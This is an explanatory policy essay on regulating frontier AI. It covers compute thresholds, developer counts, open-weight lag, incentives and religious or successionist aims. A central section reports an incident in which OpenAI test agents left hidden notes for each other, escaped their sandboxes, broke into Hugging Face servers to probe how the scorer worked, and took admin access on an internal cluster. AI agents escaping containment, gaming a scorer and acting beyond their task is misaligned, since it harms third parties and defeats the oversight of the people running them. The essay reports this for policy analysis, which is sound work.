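# Who should regulate frontier AI when many developers pursue wealth, power and religious goals

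## What the question asks and the argument behind it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those close behind them. A "frontier developer" is any organisation that trains these models, whether a company, a state body or a non-profit. Regulating frontier AI means making and enforcing binding rules for these developers. They work in several countries and have different aims. Many seek profit, some serve a government's military or economic ambitions, and a few describe their purpose in openly religious terms. The possible regulators include the companies themselves, industry bodies, national governments and international organisations. A common view holds that none of them can regulate frontier AI, because any developer that accepts limits will fall behind one that does not.

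### How developers make a frontier model, and where a rule can apply

Compute is the computing work used to train a frontier model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and they also use "compute" to mean the chips that do the work. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until the model predicts a very large body of text and other data well. As a rule of thumb, this stage takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with one trillion weights and twenty trillion tokens of data would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can make this estimate before training starts, so a legislature can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

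In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This stage strongly shapes "agents", models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The developer then tests the model and often uses it internally. Later, the developer may sell access while keeping the weights on its own servers, or publish the weights. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

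| Stage | What a rule could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or renting chips | Licences, export controls, reports of large purchases | Does not reach chips already sold |
| Training | Notice above a compute threshold, inspection of the training process | Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do |
| Internal testing and use | Secure isolation, incident reports, tests before a model helps to build its successor | Outsiders cannot see whether the developer complies |
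| Sale of access | Tests before launch, safeguards, a power to suspend access | Misses models that never go on sale |
| Publication of weights | Tests before publication | Nothing can undo a mistake |

Rules for the internal stage have attracted particular interest but are hard to write. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, counts tests of internal models among the more practical ideas, at least in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model had passed. He is more doubtful about a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. Programmers already use AI agents to improve the software that trains models, and anyone drafting a ban would have to decide whether that counts. Lorica describes himself as cautious about new regulation, but supporters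 of a ban would face the same problem.

### What counts as regulation, and three questions about the regulator

Regulation here has three parts: a rule that binds developers whether or not they agree to it, a way to check whether they comply, and a penalty if they don't. A voluntary commitment isn't binding in this sense because the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic's chief executive made this distinction in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, when he committed his company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors (Amodei, 2026). A technical standard describes how to do something well, such as isolating a test system, but binds nobody until a law or contract requires it. Deterrence relies on threats instead of a shared rule or common authority, as when a state tries to change a rival's behaviour by warning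 that it will retaliate if the rival builds a certain system.

Some government actions don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The order was compulsory, but informal negotiations ended it within weeks, and it established no general rule.

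The question "who should regulate?" contains three questions. The first is about authority, or which body has the legal right to give developers orders. This is disputed in the United States. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a Utah legislator's proposal that Congress take charge of catastrophic risks that cross state lines while the states keep matters such as fraud and deepfakes. The second is about ability, or whether a regulator has expert staff, access to information and some power that developers cannot ignore, such as control over chips. The third is about legitimacy, or whether the people subject to a regulator's decisions have good reason to accept them, given how it gained power and whom it answers to.

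A body can have one of these without the others. The Commerce Department had the ability to stop Anthropic in June, but Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. An independent research group may understand a model better than any official and still have no right to enter the developer's building.

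### The argument that no one can regulate frontier AI

The pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Many independent developers can build frontier AI.
2. The aims of some developers make them unwilling to accept limits.
3. Restraint by some developers does not reduce the danger, because the others proceed.
4. No existing institution reaches all of the developers.
5. No one could create an institution that reaches them all, and enforce its rules, in time.

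Therefore no one can regulate frontier AI.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, makes a similar argument using game theory. He lists five conditions that together produce a coordination failure: several independent actors, a two-way choice that harms others, a higher payoff from racing whatever the others do, a worse outcome for everyone when all race than when all hold back, and obstacles to enforcement. He argues that AI meets all five, and that coordinating on AI is structurally harder than coordinating on nuclear weapons was. The paper is preliminary and has a single author, who wrote it with AI assistance, so it is more useful as a clear statement of the position than as proof.

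A small model shows how the trap works. Suppose there are *n* developers, and each one that races gains a benefit *b* but does harm *c* to every developer, including itself. Each developer gains by racing if *b* is greater than *c*, but all of them would be better off if none raced when *nc* is greater than *b*. With ten developers, a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, each gains 2 by racing, whatever the others do. If all ten race, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, compared with zero if none had raced.

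Now suppose a regulator binds seven of the ten developers. The three that stay outside the rules, the holdouts, keep racing and finish with 3 − 3 = 0. The seven finish with −3. They have reason to resent the holdouts, but they are still better off than at −7, and the total harm has fallen by more than two thirds.

The numbers are invented, but they show a gap in the argument. "We cannot bind everyone" does not imply "binding some is useless". Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 support only the first claim, and the conclusion needs the second, which rests on premise 3 alone. Premise 3 is true if a single developer going ahead is enough to cause the full harm, or if the holdouts speed up enough to offset whatever the others give up. Neither condition holds for every danger from AI, so the premise needs to be tested separately for each danger.

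Dasdan's own main example, working hours, supports the same conclusion. Competition keeps hours long even as productivity rises. He finds that European institutions have only partly overcome this pressure, and at a cost, and that the gains erode. He also cites work by the economist Alberto Alesina and colleagues that attributes most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. Europe's rules changed how long Europeans work even though they did not bind its competitors.

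In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of the pessimists' picture but rejects their conclusion. He grants that a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI. He calls stopping or pausing its development infeasible, and also undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He still proposes legislation, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully each developer trains, inspects and, if necessary, holds back its models. Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would bind, and its terms would also affect his competitors.

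### The Hugging Face breach

The question became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. The company had reduced the models' safeguards so they would show their full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the open internet.

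Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in a version with full safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype of similar scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the prototype to persist at tasks and collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it.

The warning signs went back to May, when agents that could not finish their tasks during training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. By 26 May they had used the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally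 erasing the agents' notes, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

By the next day the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July the agents used credentials like these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on 41 of its production servers, take full control of at least one machine and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose, and had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster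 there.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check their method as well as their answer. The investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Some agents acknowledged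 in their reasoning logs that the attack lay outside their task, but joined anyway.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents searching for solutions online, and traces part of the cause to training. In one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

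The investigation also shows how far outside scrutiny can go without legal authority. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about that.

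Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists intrusions by other developers' models: Anthropic's into three organisations, Google's into three companies and Meta's into one. It also lists an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian health statistics portal and failed attempts on US and Canadian government websites. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though that count does not measure how serious they were.

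The political response came quickly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI paused some of its model work. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. By then, several states had passed binding laws, while federal measures remained largely voluntary. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) called Congress unprepared and urged it to set up a bipartisan commission quickly while it weighed legislation. She wanted Congress to take some steps right away, such as requiring embedded independent reviewers.

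The breach counts somewhat against the pessimistic argument, because binding only some developers would have done some good. A rule on how developers isolate and monitor their tests would have covered the research prototype, though a rule that applied only when a model goes on sale would have missed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so Congress could impose such a testing rule on all four without a treaty or the consent of any foreign holdout.

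It is less certain how long that will remain true. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and a rule for American laboratories would not govern what people elsewhere do with weights they have downloaded. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the intruder's commands, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards. But an attacker could also run an open-weight model without being blocked by a provider's filter.

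## How many developers can build frontier AI

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that many independent developers can build frontier AI. Whether that is true depends on what "build" means. A handful of companies train the most capable models. Several others reach a similar level some months later, and a much larger number of people and firms download published models and adapt them. The leading companies are few enough to meet in one room, but no regulator could list every frontier developer if all of these groups count.

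### Counting the developers

Most recent counts put about five companies at the frontier. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. In the newsletter's view, three of the five have had poor results for their money, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also counts roughly five. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* gives the highest figure, "five, six, or seven", citing Chinese open-weight models and heavy spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX.

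Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, believes that five developers had the most compute in 2025 and 2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI. All five are American, but the estimates cover only American developers so far. Test scores also suggest that American developers lead. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Using this index, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

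The developers a few months behind are mainly Chinese. In Epoch AI's data to May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. The best models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 150 and 152. DeepSeek, also Chinese, scored 146 with a model from December 2025 and has since released a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six Chinese firms, so four to six is a reasonable estimate for this group. Someone who judges developers more by results than by spending might move one or two of the five American developers into this group.

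A count by training compute includes developers from more countries. Epoch AI identified 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Twelve developers made them: seven American, three Chinese, the French company Mistral and the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Another 22 models might have passed that threshold. But the list, like legal compute thresholds, is a poor guide to who is near the frontier now. It includes developers whose qualifying models are two or more years old, and it leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose recent models probably took about half the threshold amount of compute.

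Nobody has a reliable count of the developers who can only adapt published weights. One reason, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is that people can pass on copies and run them on private systems that no one monitors. Equipment is not a serious barrier to adapting weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

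| Group | Approximate number, late 2026 | Where | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | 5 (published counts run from 2 to 7) | United States | Billions of dollars and very large numbers of advanced chips |
| A few months behind | 4 to 6 | China | Much less compute, used efficiently, and some borrowing from the leaders |
| Able only to adapt published weights | No reliable count | Worldwide | A download and rented or consumer chips |

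Frontier AI includes models close behind the leaders, so the premise is about the first two rows, which cover around ten developers in two countries. Although he is pessimistic, Dasdan cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage a shared resource under certain conditions, including a small group, clear boundaries and the capacity to monitor members. Ten developers meet at least the first condition. Khan concludes that because the United States has only about five developers to assess, its government might do the job faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

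### What keeps the frontier group small

Compute is the largest barrier. The model in the earlier example needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish training in about 35 days, while 10,000 would need almost a year, by which time the leading developers would have moved on to newer models.

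The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, because researchers have to test whether a method still works at larger scale. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Its spending has kept rising since, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms would struggle to match this from sales, since their combined AI revenue is about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

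The leading developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. One H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a million draw up to 700 megawatts, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Cooling and networking use additional power.

Skilled staff are scarce too, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

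A developer with few chips, however, has strong reasons to use them efficiently, and can try risky ideas that would be too expensive to test in a much larger training run. DeepSeek has produced several efficient methods this way. But companies with plenty of compute produced many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, though it does not rule this out and calls its evidence limited.

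### Where the supply chain narrows

The developers depend on a few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Google therefore both competes with them and supplies them. It also controls more AI computing power than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, largely because it has its own chips, TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

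Even fewer companies operate further back in the supply chain. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced chips for Nvidia and Google. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory these chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits. This concentration is why proposals for checking compliance with an international agreement often involve monitoring chips.

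Many frontier developers are only partly independent. They set their own aims, but a few suppliers, and the governments that can give those suppliers orders, affect how fast they can advance. American export controls already limit Chinese developers, whose domestic chip industry is behind. These developers can get around the controls, for example by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was much less sure about what would happen after that.

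Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. More than half was therefore used by other organizations or for other purposes, such as choosing what to show people on social media. A rich company or state could buy or divert enough of it to compete with the leading developers, though Meta's experience suggests that having the compute would not guarantee a leading model.

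### How capability spreads

The simplest way for AI capabilities to spread is open-weight release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets the model's full abilities without paying for its training. The developer can no longer monitor conversations or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

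How much spreads this way depends on what a few companies decide to publish, and they change their minds. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving toward closed ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3. By October, the model was open-weight.

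A developer can imitate a stronger model even when that model's weights are private, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Engineers loosely call this distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with its Claude models. Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

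How well imitation works depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. Imitators may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to produce models that reason well across many kinds of task. Epoch AI guesses that imitation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but doesn't remove it.

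The leading developers could close this channel by selling less access to their models. Big Technology argues that they may eventually profit more from keeping their best models for their own products than from selling access to competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea, saying he wants everyone to have the technology.

Ideas spread too, through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, although the figure for o1 is speculative. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately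 would need about three months for a new training run, and the leaders can also copy useful ideas from their followers.

Stealing a model's weights would be the most sudden way to get frontier AI. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would avoid the cost of training, but would still need chips to run the model and would have to steal again to keep up with newer models. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took only code, but an attacker could use similar skills to steal weights.

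### How far behind the open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. The gap in capability averaged eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

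"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because an open-weight model passes if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag grows from four months to six. The real gap could be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers train towards the public tests. The leading companies also sometimes don't release their best models, so the index doesn't include them.

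AISI measured hacking ability separately. It gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

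AISI treats the comparison on simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it had only a few networks and none had defenders. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result does not show whether open-weight developers can match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

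Its successor, GLM-5.3, shows why a single benchmark can mislead. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios. But when Epoch AI combined several hacking benchmarks in October, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models. The gap may matter less for everyday work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

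These estimates use different tests and periods, so they cannot show whether the lag is now growing or shrinking, but in all of them it is a matter of months. A rule that kept a dangerous ability out of the public versions of closed models would therefore protect people for less than a year, unless it also applied to developers of open-weight models.

### Why a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper

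Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute. If a capability costs *C* to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, it will cost *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. A capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $111 million after two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about $28 million if it improves sixfold. The cost would fall to $10 million after about four years at the lower rate and about two and a half years at the higher one.

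Both rates are assumptions, and the true rate could lie outside them. Errors also compound. If the factor by which costs fall each year is double the assumed one, the cost after two years will be a quarter of the estimate. Epoch AI's data shows how hard the rate is to measure. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, scored about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with roughly a ninth of the training compute, which suggests a very fast rate. But the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been released only three months earlier, too short a time for algorithms to improve eightfold. Such comparisons also reflect imitation, differences between companies, and errors in the compute estimates, some of which are little better than guesses.

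The example doesn't account for cheaper chips, which would lower the cost further. But $111 million would pay only for the final training run, and a newcomer would need to know how to carry it out. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. Some improvements also save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a newcomer with a small budget might not get the full benefit.

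Meanwhile, the leaders keep spending more. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a leader's training budget would grow from $1 billion to $16 billion in two years. If the cost of matching a given model fell to a third each year, a newcomer could then match the leader's original $1 billion model for $111 million. But the leader's budget would have grown from nine times to 144 times that amount, leaving the newcomer further behind the current frontier.

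Few developers can reach the moving frontier, but more and more can reach any fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2017, 32 in 2022 and 127 in 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Dasdan lists low entry barriers among the reasons why coordination on AI will fail, but the barriers are low only for building models that match older ones and remain high for building the next generation.

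The number of developers that matters depends on the danger. If only the newest models can cause a certain harm, a regulator has to deal with about ten developers, and the first to build such a model will probably be American. If a fixed level of ability is enough, the number of people who have it will keep growing after the leaders have moved past it. Some hacking is already in the second category. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

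## What wealth, power and religious aims do to a developer's response to rules

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that some developers' aims make them unwilling to accept limits. That is probably true, but a regulator can impose limits without their consent. Few companies would pay tax if it were optional, yet governments collect it. The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic did not depend on whether the company wanted money, influence or a safer world.

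A developer's aims still affect how it responds to rules. A developer that badly wants to continue development will spend more on evading a rule, moving abroad or lobbying for its repeal. A measure that works well on a developer with one aim may have no effect on a developer with another, or may even backfire. Agreements between states also depend on what each state wants, because states have no authority above them.

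### Wealth

A developer that only wants money will break a rule if the gain is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that releasing a model three months early, without the required tests, would bring in an extra $2 billion, and that the developer sees a one-in-four chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $8 billion to deter it. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain even if the company were certain to be fined.

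Losing a market can cost a developer far more than a fine, and EU law also lets regulators withdraw a model from sale. The threat of losing a market can also affect how a developer handles models it never sells. OpenAI never planned to sell the prototype involved in the Hugging Face breach, but it had other products on the market, and a government could make permission to sell those conditional on how the company runs its internal tests. The threat is weaker against a developer that has few customers in that government's country or gives its weights away.

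Liability makes developers pay for the harm they do to others. In the earlier example of ten developers, each gained a benefit of 3 by racing and did harm of 1 to every developer, including itself. If courts made each developer pay for the harm it did to the other nine, racing would leave it with 3 − 1 − 9 = −7. A developer interested only in money would then stop racing, even without an agreement among the ten.

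That result assumes that someone can trace the harm and that the developer can pay for it. Hugging Face could not tell whose AI system had attacked it. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than $50 billion, so for its owners a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion is no worse than one that costs $50 billion. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit, though no insurer could cover the worst disasters.

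Companies also object less to a cost when their rivals have to pay it too. If only one developer has to run expensive tests, it may lose customers to the others, but if all of them do, they can pass much of the cost on to customers. A company can therefore sincerely support a law requiring something it would not do alone. It may also support the law because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. So the desire for wealth does not always give a developer a reason to resist rules, and premise 2 is weakest for developers that pursue wealth.

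### Power

Power is relative, so a developer or state that wants it cares about how far ahead of its rivals it is, and may accept large losses if its rivals lose as much. Fines have little effect on a developer that a government supports, because the government can reimburse the developer or decline to collect the fines.

Suppose two rivals would each advance ten steps in a year, and a limit would cut this to five. If only one obeys the limit, it falls five steps behind. If both obey, each gives up half its progress but neither falls behind. If one secretly ignores the limit, it gets five steps ahead while the other believes they are level. So a state that wants power may worry less about how much a limit slows it down than about proof that its rivals are complying.

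States have accepted expensive limits when their rivals accepted them too. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped battleships and agreed to keep their remaining fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. But many Japanese naval officers resented Japan's lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

An agreement on AI would raise the same problem, because equal treatment means different things to a leader and a follower. If China and the United States agreed not to train anything stronger than today's best model, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. If they agreed to stop all new training, the gap would remain. Each country could argue that the version that favored it was fair.

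A state's response to rules also depends on what kind of power it wants. A state that mainly fears falling behind can accept parity, but one that wants a decisive lead gains nothing from equal limits unless it comes to think it might lose the race or lose control of its own systems. American policy contains elements of both. The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that President Trump has often said the United States must remain ahead of China and has called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". The White House said that he and Amodei discussed Americans' concerns about AI and how to keep the country dominant over dinner in September.

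A company that wants power is easier to deal with than a state because a government can impose the same limit on the company and its domestic rivals. Congress could do this for all the leading companies. Premise 2 is much stronger for the American and Chinese governments, but part of their unwillingness to accept limits comes from doubt about what the other side would do. Better proof of compliance could reduce that doubt.

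### Religious and quasi-religious aims

A developer might also regard building AI as a duty, in which case neither fines nor equal limits would work in the usual way. In the previous example of two rivals, a developer that values its lead would respond differently to them than one that wants superhuman AI to exist and does not mind who builds it.

| What the developer values | Neither obeys a limit | Only this developer obeys | Both obey |
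|---|---|---|---|
| Its lead over the rival, in steps | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Total progress by both, in steps | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Equal limits make an agreement acceptable to the first developer but are the worst outcome for the second, because they stop the rival from continuing the work. A developer that believes it has a special calling to build the system itself would behave more like the first.

The clearest documented example of an openly religious aim is Way of the Future, a church founded by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars. He registered it in California in 2015, but it attracted little notice until *Wired* wrote about it two years later. Solon (2017), in *Deus ex machina*, quotes the mission in its state filing: "To develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The filing added that understanding and worshipping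 this Godhead would help improve society. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina* notes that "realization" could mean either discovering a Godhead that already exists or building one. Levandowski explained the idea in less mystical terms, telling *Wired* that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god, according to Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* says the church intended a peaceful transfer of power from humans to machines, with Levandowski in charge.

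The church was very small by the standards of AI development. Levandowski began closing it in June 2020, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced on Slashdot, and gave all of its money, $175,172, to the legal defence fund of the civil rights organisation NAACP. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reported that the church formally dissolved at the end of 2020. Its tax filings show the same amount in its account as far back as 2017, which suggests it did little between then and its closure. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that sum would buy about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the earlier frontier model example.

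In November 2023 Anthony Levandowski announced that he was reviving his Church of AI. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* reports his own estimate that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. Neither version of the church is known to have trained a frontier model.

Some people believe that AI should succeed humanity, a view often called successionism. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. The best-known defender today is probably Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for succession and welcome it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority governs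 humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Sutton's argument starts from a premise close to the pessimists' claim that no one can regulate frontier AI, although most of them dread the outcome he welcomes. A working regulator would undermine his argument that succession is inevitable, but not his view that it would be good. Sutton works at the University of Alberta and at Keen Technologies, a small company, neither of which is a frontier developer. He also thinks that large language models, the kind of system the leading developers have built, are the wrong route to intelligence.

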